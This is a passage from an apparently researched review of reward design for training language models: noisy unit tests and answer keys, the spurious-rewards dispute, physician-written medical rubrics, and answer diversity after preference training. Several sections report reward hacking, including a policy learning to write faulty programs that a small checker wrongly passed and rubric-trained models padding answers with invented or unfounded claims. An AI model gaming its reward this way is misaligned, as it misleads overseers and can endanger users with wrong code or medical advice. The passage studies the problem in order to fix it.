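| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

Error rates of 10% and 20% lowered scores only slightly, but the intervals include a loss of about three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs scored on the same 90 test problems, and a new set of problems would add more uncertainty. At a 50% error rate, the late score averaged 0.355, below the untrained model's, and differed very widely between runs.

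The loss at 40% was mostly in reliability. In a smaller set of runs, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%. Noise also did little harm in a short check on graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3 8B rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with rewards flipped in 30% of groups, in one run each.

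These results look better than those of Rad and colleagues, whose model lost more than a quarter of its improvement at a J of 0.7. Qwen3 8B kept nearly all of its improvement with 20% of groups flipped, which gives a J of 0.6. One likely reason is that it trained on each problem many more times than Rad and colleagues' model, which trained on each one twice. Judging by the training settings, each MBPP problem came up about 33 times, with new errors each time, so the correct verdicts almost always outnumbered the flipped ones.

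### Checkers with consistent faults

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter checker, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the checker gave kept rising. Qwen3 8B was apparently getting better at writing programs that the smaller checker wrongly passed.

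Both checkers passed more than 90% of correct programs, so the problem was probably the incorrect programs they also passed. Each checker was used in only one run and judged its own policy's programs, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Still, a policy that earns more approval while its programs get worse resembles one trained on the verdicts of people who miss bugs.

Cai and colleagues deliberately built consistent faults into a checker. It accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats but 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. It always gave the same verdict on the same solution to a problem. After training with this checker, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved an average of 17.6% of problems, down from 20.3% before training. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was at least 0.35 for every format, so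 the simple theory would have predicted an improvement. The experiment does not separate the effect of repeating errors from the effect of tying them to a format.

When developers can estimate the error rates, they can compensate for them. If 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of correct answers fail, Cai and colleagues replace an observed reward R with

(R − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

A pass then counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14, so a correct answer scores 1 on average (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and a wrong answer scores 0. A second correction uses only the rate of false failures. With the format-dependent checker, the first correction raised the average to 31.2% and the second to 31.9%.

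GRPO normally subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the first correction, so the researchers skip that step. The corrected runs therefore differ from the uncorrected ones in this step as well as in their estimates of the error rates, and some of the improvement may come from skipping it.

Rechecking rejected answers with a language model did not reliably help by itself. For three of the four models in the first table, it gave a lower average than the rules alone. The most likely explanation is that it recovered some correct answers but also accepted wrong ones.

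### The dispute over spurious rewards

The strongest claim for tolerance of errors is that some models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace this claim to Shao and colleagues (2025), who reported that a Qwen model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers when both were tested on MATH-500. Shao's team thought that training drew out ways of reasoning the model had already learned from text.

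Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with random rewards, reversed rewards and rewards that favoured the model's most common wrong answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to shortcuts through memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead proposes that random rewards, combined with GRPO's clipping, mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

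The effect does not carry over well to other models. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 128 runs in which OLMo-2 models trained on random rewards. Scores rose in 45 runs and fell in 75.

Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answer keys in the data were correct. The keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect, but eight of the 20 they looked at were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer, compared the keys with these lists and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems whose keys were almost certainly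 wrong.

Training on these keys gave accuracy 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than training on correct keys, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on other competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Keys made of random numbers from 1 to 1,000 were worse, leaving the model's accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% lower than before training.

The rebuttal does not refute all of the original observation. Training with every key wrong still improved the model's results at the first attempt, though it solved fewer problems when given several attempts. A theory based on J alone would predict a collapse, because a wrong key rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones. But that theory treats problems separately, and a model can learn general habits from all of them, such as finishing its answer and boxing it. Improvement after training is therefore poor evidence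 that the rewards were accurate.

Zhu and Kang also found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, starting with a loss of 1.5% when a tenth were wrong. The MBPP results at 10% are compatible with this, since their interval includes a loss of that size. At 50%, the two experiments had very different results because the errors were distributed differently. Plesner and colleagues flipped half the groups, which cancelled out the rewards on every problem. Zhu and Kang gave half the problems wrong keys, and the model kept learning from the other half, whose keys were correct.

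### From simulated noise to human mistakes

A human mistake in an answer key recurs every time the problem comes up, unlike most simulated noise. Zhu and Kang used 16 answers per problem and three passes through the data, so one such mistake would determine 48 rewards, whereas a mistaken preference affects only one comparison.

Human mistakes, unlike random noise, also tend to coincide with the model's. The wrong answer keys in the mathematics experiment were the model's own errors, so it was already likely to produce them, and its rewards were on average 149% higher than with correct keys.

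A checker's error rate can be misleading. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, 20% contain a subtle fault that the tests never catch, and 70% fail visibly. All the correct programs pass, and so do 20 of the 90 wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.78. That is better than the checker that flipped 20% of MBPP groups. But training can only remove the visible failures. If the programs that pass keep their relative shares, training will end with every program passing, two-thirds of them faulty, and a J of zero. Rad and colleagues' analysis of competing solutions suggests a worse result, because among solutions with equal rewards, the one that is most common at the start tends to take over.

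The best evidence on real human error comes from questions about databases. BIRD is a collection of such questions, each paired with a query meant to answer it, written in the database language SQL. Zhu and Kang checked 600 randomly chosen training examples from BIRD by hand, with one researcher proposing corrections and another verifying them. They corrected 372, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models trained on the originals were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on a separately corrected test set.

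The correction formula that had worked for Cai and colleagues did not reliably help. Models trained with it on the original examples still performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than those trained on corrected data. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on all problems, but people make more errors on ambiguous questions.

This experiment supports paying for careful work, since the models, questions and training method stayed the same while people improved the examples. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because it did not compare general raters with database specialists on the same 600 examples. Much of the gain may have come from having a second, equally qualified person check the work.

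### What people still supply

Automatic checking changes people's work more than it eliminates it. People still have to choose problems that the model can solve only some of the time, write the answer keys and decide which cases the tests should cover. In the second-largest-number example, a programmer who adds one test list with repeated values corrects the reward for every program the model will write for that task. Language models now write many of the tests, according to Rad and colleagues, which saves labour but adds errors that the model and the tests may share.

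A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so comparing final answers doesn't show whether the proof is correct. Even when a problem asks for a final answer, a solution that gets it right can contain a false step. Zhu and Kang leave training that checks intermediate steps to future work. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If the proof isn't written in a formal language, a mathematician has to read it.

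Unit tests also don't measure readability or design. A clear ten-line function and a tangled hundred-line one earn the same reward if both pass, though the second will be harder to maintain. Because the NVIDIA engineers paid attention to comments and style, their judgements were a poor guide to correctness. Those judgements might still be useful if developers collected them separately, for programs that had already passed the tests.

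The leading systems of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics and programming than the small models in most of these experiments. Their scores cannot show how much of that strength came from raters because, as Lambert pointed out, outsiders do not know what feedback was used to train them.

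## Expert judgement written as scoring rubrics

Treatment plans, readings of contracts and explanations of failed chemical reactions need an expert to judge them, but a training run may produce hundreds of thousands of answers. To save time, an expert can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to a prompt. The expert writes it once, and a language model can then apply it to every answer the policy produces. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational testing and note that some rubrics take their criteria from legal statutes or financial guidelines. Most of the training experiments below are in medicine, with some in science and none in law.

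### From four criteria to one reward

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a headache. A physician might write the four criteria below. The weights are those that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to pitfalls, which are common mistakes an answer should avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
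|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen and aspirin (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Says which headaches need urgent care (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests rest and fluids (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does not exceed the daily limit for paracetamol (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

A language model judge checks whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Answer C, which recommends ibuprofen, gets (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. A verifiable reward is the special case of a single criterion that a program can check.

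GRPO turns these four rewards into advantages of +1.07, +0.68, −0.23 and −1.53. The ibuprofen answer gets −0.23, so training makes it only slightly less likely, although ibuprofen could cause serious bleeding in this patient. If the other three answers had all been as unhelpful as D, its advantage would have been +1.73, and training would have reinforced it. Partial credit lets a model learn from a group in which no answer is fully right, but it can also reward a dangerous answer for its harmless parts.

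Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall and needs no numerical weights, but makes it harder to see why an answer scored badly.

### HealthBench and its physicians

Much of the evidence on medical rubrics comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. Because points can be negative, a physician can set a penalty for recommending ibuprofen that outweighs the points from the rest of the answer.

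OpenAI also had physicians check whether answers met certain criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether a given answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians' 77.5% agreement was a little over a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

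Differences between physicians in overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians did not measurably disagree less within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had judged, so they could easily have missed an effect.

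All these verdicts concern the 34 criteria in HealthBench's consensus subset. The subset includes general criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to hospital or asks for missing information, but not those physicians wrote for a single conversation. Physicians can evidently agree that a criterion matters but disagree on whether an answer meets it. Their agreement might be higher or lower for a specific fact, such as a dose.

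### Training on rubrics

Few public datasets contain expert-written rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and OpenAI's o3-mini the science rubrics, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Each model was given the question and a reference answer from an expert or a stronger language model, which was used in place of an expert's guidance.

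The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as judge. Compared with training on the judge's mark out of 10 with no rubric, the best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini produced both the training rewards and the test scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. Writing a rubric for each question worked better than using the same four general criteria for every question.

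A language model can also copy a mistake into a rubric. One of the published science questions asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the model wrote an important criterion requiring an explanation of immulcifiers. A policy trained on this rubric earns reward for accepting a word that a chemist would probably have corrected.

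In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physician-written rubrics exist, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark out of 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
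| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points to the judge's plain mark, and the two together added twelve. The 1.1-point difference between physician-written and model-written rubrics is too small to show that either is better. But clinicians had vetted the reference answers in HealthBench, so the best model-written rubrics still drew on expert knowledge, which the language model turned into criteria.

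Weighting the criteria by importance seems to have mattered little. In another set of runs with model-written rubrics, removing the labels marking criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Rubrics without an expert

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also removed the reference answer. For each HealthBench question, the policy writes eight answers. A frozen copy of the original model merges them into one, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria describing what is good about the merged answer. Each answer's reward is the share of these criteria it meets, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers compared this with training on the physicians' own criteria, and with asking a judge whether each answer matched the merged one. They tested all the models on 500 other conversations, using physicians' rubrics.

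| Model | Before training | Physicians' rubrics | Model's own rubrics | Match with merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Physicians' rubrics and the model's own rubrics gave similar results for Qwen and Llama, but the model's own did better for Gemma (each score has a standard error of 0.01). This is surprising, because a test based on physicians' criteria should favour models trained on physicians' criteria. One possible reason is that a physician's rubric stays the same throughout training, while the model keeps writing new ones based on its latest answers.

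These small models miss more than half the available points. Many of their faults may be omissions that they can already detect, such as not telling the user to see a doctor. If so, physicians' criteria would be more useful for a stronger model, whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

One of the published rubrics also rewards invented facts, a problem that a rise in the average score could hide. A user asked for an admission note on a 71-year-old man with a stroke. The model-written criteria required the note to list a statin among his medications and to record that he had no chest pain and no recent falls, none of which the user had mentioned. A policy could meet those criteria only by making up parts of a patient's medical record. A physician reading the rubric would probably have struck them out.

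### Making a few expert judgements go further

Developers can also ask experts to grade a small sample of answers and explain their grades, then build a rubric from the explanations. Bansal, Amer and colleagues did this in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) for a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, and the researchers condensed their explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's meaning, keeping names and numbers, being specific and being well formed. Before training, the researchers checked that a judge using this rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had.

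They combined the rubric score with a measure of how well each query retrieved the answer. A model trained on this reward placed up to 6% more of the relevant results in the top three than one trained on a pass-or-fail reward. Under the pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups contained rewrites with different scores, so the model learned nothing from most groups. The combined reward raised that share to 44%.

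It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts, because the new reward also graded retrieval more finely. The authors, who work for the investment company Vanguard, present the method as suited to finance, but they trained and tested it on general-knowledge questions with known answers.

A rubric written before training may stop being useful as the policy changes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore collected new written feedback during training. A weaker model graded the policy's answers, and an expert periodically wrote detailed critiques of a sample. The researchers used these critiques either to rewrite the weaker model's rubric or to fine-tune that model to judge as the expert does. They tested this method on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and on plans for AI safety experiments written by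 Claude Haiku 4.5.

They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements.

| How the weaker grader used expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

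The main limitation is that no human expert took part. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans, so a result of 100% means that the policy did as well, by another language model's judgement, as a directly trained policy would have. A human expert would be slower and might not explain every judgement so fully. Even the story run that used the fewest expert judgements needed about 3,000, which would take a person 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

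Fine-tuning on the critiques recovered much more of the improvement than turning them into rubrics did, possibly because a short list of criteria loses part of the expert's judgement. This may be a greater problem with human experts because, like the business experts described earlier, they cannot always state their criteria.

### Disputed guidelines and uncertain cases

A rubric criterion can treat a recommendation as a fact. One of the medical questions published by Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection, and the rubric makes "about 150" essential. If a newer guideline advised a different amount, a model that followed the guideline would lose reward every time, as it would with a wrong answer key.

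Giving a doubtful criterion a low weight does not always limit its effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 answers in a group meet every other criterion and half of them meet the doubtful one, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the doubtful criterion's weight is 0.3 or 1.0. A minor criterion can therefore have a large effect late in training, once the model reliably meets the major ones.

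Clinical guidelines change over time and differ between countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) builds test cases from differences between older and current editions of a clinical guide, and between its US and international editions. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that its criteria, which rely mostly on British and American guidance, may not suit other health systems. No published experiment seems to compare a policy trained on a current guideline with a policy trained on an outdated or disputed one, so the size of the guideline's effect on the policy is unknown.

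Recording the evidence behind each criterion would make such problems easier to find. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a different benchmark, for which fourteen clinicians in China tried to make that link. Each criterion that makes a medical claim cites a source, and its wording reflects how certain the evidence is, so "should be considered" and "diagnostic of" indicate different levels of certainty. When a guideline changes, a developer can look up the criteria that cite it. A rubric like this can also reward an answer for stating that the evidence is weak.

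HealthBench provides some evidence on uncertain cases. Physicians had labelled a subset of its conversations by whether they involved uncertainty, and of what kind. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare how often physicians disagreed about the answers.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
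| Information missing or question unclear | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Disagreement doubled when the user had left something out, but it was no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Physicians may still have disagreed about treatment in the uncertain cases, because the consensus criteria are general, and two physicians who would prescribe different drugs can agree that an answer expressed suitable doubt. Of seven groups of criteria, the one on expressing uncertainty had the lowest rate of disagreement, 19.2%. On questions that medicine has not settled, a rubric may therefore be more reliable if it scores how an answer handles the uncertainty than if it requires one conclusion. Another option is to include the disagreement in the scoring. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge how urgently patients need care, separates cases on which physicians agree from ambiguous ones, and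 on the ambiguous ones it compares the model with the spread of physicians' opinions.

### Standards that people can inspect, and errors they did not foresee

People apply a rubric's specific criteria more consistently than they apply a single overall rating. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.915 for total scores on rubrics written for particular cases, while several broad ratings of the same consultations were less reproducible.

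Developers can also read a rubric and correct it, which is much harder to do with a reward model's hidden bias toward long answers. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, that give full marks for doing "at least one of the following". Of 219 such criteria, 52 gave full marks to an answer that did exactly one of the things listed. A policy trained on a criterion like this gets no extra reward for covering the other items. When Dixit and Hosseini split the lists into separate criteria, scores in the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, though the ranking of six models stayed the same. The physicians may have intended the original scoring, so whether to split a list is a clinical decision, but the rubric at least lets developers see that there is a decision to make.

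The same study used five language models to look for flaws in the criteria. By majority vote, the models flagged 56% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong goal, and found something missing from the rubrics for 89% of conversations. These rates are rough because the models often disagreed and no clinicians checked their judgements.

Omissions are the more serious weakness, because a rubric can penalise only the errors its author foresaw. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into medical answers without consulting the rubrics, then scored the original and altered versions. Clinical reviewers assessed a sample and judged in 80% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet both versions often received the same score under the rubrics in HealthBench and two other benchmarks. In one example, a dose a hundred times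 too high did not visibly change the score.

Criteria that check particular facts contributed much of a detailed rubric's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often a detailed rubric scored the correct answer higher, counting ties as half. On the hardest pairs the result was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Without the fact-checking criteria it fell to 0.66, and the share of tied scores rose from 4% to 39%.

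A policy can exploit these gaps during training. If the rubric rewards each relevant point and penalises few false ones, adding claims raises the reward even when some are wrong. Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which training on rubrics made answers more complete but less factual. Ye and Benton observed a similar failure with stories, where the weaker grader's scores kept rising while the expert model's scores stopped improving or fell. Revising the rubric again after the first revision brought no further gains.

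Farrow and colleagues caught more errors of known types by adding criteria for them, but somebody has to think of each type in advance. Checking an answer's claims against retrieved medical sources caught some errors that no criterion covered. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so using either as a penalty in training could teach a model to avoid true statements.

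## Whether training on preferences narrows a model's answers

Answer keys, unit tests and rubrics score one answer at a time, so they don't measure answer diversity, which is the number of different positions or ideas a model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. Low diversity is harmless when the question is an integral, but may not be when it is about drug policy. Theory predicts that training on preferences with a small KL weight reduces diversity. To test this on real models, researchers first have to decide when two answers count as different.

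### Counting different answers

Researchers usually ask a model the same question between five and 50 times, with random sampling on so that the answers can vary, then group similar answers. The method that takes the least computation compares wording. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) splits each answer into overlapping pairs of characters, then divides the number of pairs that two answers share by the number that occur in either. Two answers that score at least 0.4 go into the same group. Another method compares meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things, and researchers group answers whose lists are close enough.

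Suppose a model gives three answers when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds: "Nothing happens", "The seeds will not harm you" and "The seeds will harm you". The last two share 22 of 26 character pairs, a score of 0.85, so a comparison of wording groups them together even though they contradict each other. "Nothing happens" and "The seeds will not harm you" score only 0.14, although most readers would take them as the same answer. Grouping by meaning would also produce two groups, but it would put these two answers together instead.

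With real answers, even the number of groups depends on how the answers are compared. Liu took ten samples for each of 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of the questions when compared by wording, and for 79% when compared by embeddings. On 322 questions, the wording varied but all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning. Under a stricter test of meaning, in which each answer must logically imply the other, the answers formed a single group for only 6% to 9% of a 200-question subset, because an extra detail in one answer is enough to separate it from another.

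Liu's absolute percentages are doubtful for another reason. The reported share of questions whose answers all fall into one group rises from 28% to 55% as the overlap required for grouping rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can split groups but not merge them, so the share should fall. Either the figures or the description must be wrong. Comparisons between models are safer if the same rule applies to both.

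A third method counts answers as different only if a user would find the difference meaningful. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) call this functional diversity in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. What counts as different depends on the task, such as the viewpoint for advice or the method for a mathematics problem. For example, solving 2⁸ = 4ˣ by rewriting 4 as 2² is functionally different from solving it with logarithms, although both give x = 4.

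Jain and colleagues asked 11 people to label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. The majority labels had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure of shared vocabulary, 0.78 with embeddings, and 0.90 to 0.94 with the judgments of language models that were told which kind of difference mattered for each task. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, and people agreed least about creative writing. The researchers left mathematics out of this check because the annotators did not have the training to judge solution methods, so the counts of different solution methods rely on language models' judgments alone.

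### The same model before and after post-training

The simplest kind of study compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version. Liu did this for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, sampling ten answers to each of the first 200 TruthfulQA questions. He ran the same test on two smaller families of models whose developers had also published a version from partway through post-training. These figures all come from grouping answers by wording.

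| Model and stage | Average number of groups among ten answers | Questions with only one group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, after all post-training | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, after imitation training | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| Zephyr (the same model after DPO) | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after imitation training | 9.02 | 0.0% |
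| Tülu 3 (the same model after DPO and verifiable rewards) | 9.31 | 0.5% |

The fall for Qwen3-14B is large, but it results from everything Alibaba did after pretraining, including training the model to imitate example answers. Alibaba has not released a version of the model from between the stages, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from training on preferences.

Part of the measured narrowing may also come from cutting the answers short. Liu's main experiments stopped each answer at 40 tokens, which leaves room for little more than an opening sentence. In a check on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the post-trained model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30 and cut the share of single-group questions from 32% to 8%. The abstract, however, reports a share of 33.5% at 200 tokens on 200 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller check. The base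 model's share stayed close to zero at every length, so some narrowing remains, but the gap between 9.26 and 3.58 probably overstates it for answers of normal length.

### The dispute over which stage is responsible

Liu concludes from the Mistral models that DPO causes the collapse and imitation training does not, but the evidence is thin. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 during each stage, imitation training and DPO. Only the share of single-group questions supports Liu's conclusion, and it rose from 1.5% (three questions) to 4.0% (eight questions). In the Tülu 3 family, the average rose slightly after imitation training, and the final model's answers were not significantly less varied than the base model's.

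Both families used DPO with a KL weight of 0.1, so that setting cannot explain why their results differ, but the training data may. Tülu 3's developers used preferences from several fields, corrected them for length and then added training with verifiable rewards, so Liu describes the severity of narrowing as dependent on the recipe. Neither family came close to the near-total collapse that is theoretically possible at this KL weight, but grouping answers by wording would not detect narrowing in a model that argued for the same position in ten different ways.

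*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured similarity in meaning instead and reached a different conclusion. It used 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which had found similar answers both within and between models. For each request, it took 50 answers from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models after each training stage and averaged the similarity of the answers' embeddings. Similarity was already high after imitation training, mostly above 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. DPO and verifiable rewards raised it only modestly. The ranking of requests by similarity also changed little, with rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994 between one stage and the next.

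Both teams tested an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Liu found that about nine in ten answers were different after imitation training, while Fortier and colleagues found answers that read like paraphrases of one another. Both can be right because a model can word the same idea in many ways. The teams also used different questions. An average embedding similarity of 0.7 is less extreme than it sounds because answers to the same request share a topic, which makes their embeddings similar even when their claims differ. The requests also came from a set known to produce similar answers.

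### Whether the base model was already narrow

Imitation training could have created the uniformity or brought out something the base model had already learned. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate about 950 general example answers plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 used the five test topics or the images usually attached to them. The trained model still favoured one image each for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, while its metaphors for hope stayed varied.

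They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When this was the metaphor the model already used most often, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers to the same request. When it was the model's sixth most common metaphor, the share was 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food metaphors at all, such as time as a sandwich, and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

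Fortier and colleagues conclude that imitation data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that it cannot introduce convergence, since five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor among roughly a thousand examples were enough to teach it. Commercial developers use far larger collections, in which a favourite phrase or opinion could easily recur that often. The researchers reply that models converge on many answers that never occur in the training examples.

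The researchers also tested the effect of changing only the prompt, without any training. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and after the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of its continuations compared time to a river. With the same prompt, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases respectively. Time was the extreme case. For the other four topics, the most common image accounted for 16% to 56% of continuations.

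A base model continues text in many voices, and it loses some of its variety when it writes in an assistant's voice, even with its weights unchanged. Post-training makes that voice permanent, which complicates every comparison between a base model and an assistant. The 9.26 groups from the base version of Qwen3-14B, for example, may partly reflect the absence of an assistant's voice. Base models may also have picked up the voice from assistants' answers in their pretraining text. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

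Jain and colleagues provide the main evidence that preference training need not reduce useful variety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further with DPO and GRPO, using two KL weights for each method and two collections of prompts. Functional diversity did not collapse and sometimes increased. However, Meta had already post-trained this model, so the experiment could not measure any diversity lost at that earlier stage. On requests for advice, five samples contained only 1.75 different viewpoints on average before the extra training, so there was little diversity left to lose. A decline was more possible on practical problems with several solutions, where five samples contained 4.20 different solutions on average. They describe these runs as exploratory, and GPT-4o alone judged which answers were different.

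Each of these studies compares stages of training rather than kinds of rater. GPT-4 judged the UltraFeedback preferences used to train Zephyr, and Jain and colleagues used a reward model's scores. Neither involved a group of experts, so neither can show that training toward an expert consensus narrows answers. Answers that converge during imitation training do so before any preference data is used, although whoever wrote the example answers, expert or not, may have contributed to the convergence.

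### Which answers disappear

A fall in answer diversity can be an improvement. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, the post-trained Qwen3-14B sometimes gave the popular misquotation "The British are coming!" and sometimes the historical "The Regulars are coming out". A model that always gave the historical version would give less varied but more accurate answers. TruthfulQA contains many such questions, so lower diversity on it does not necessarily mean that a model has lost any view worth keeping.

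Liu notes that Qwen3-14B also repeated wrong answers. A common way to detect errors is to take several samples and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the model is unsure, but this fails when all ten samples agree. The model's uncertainty over individual tokens still gave a faint signal on these questions, scoring 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

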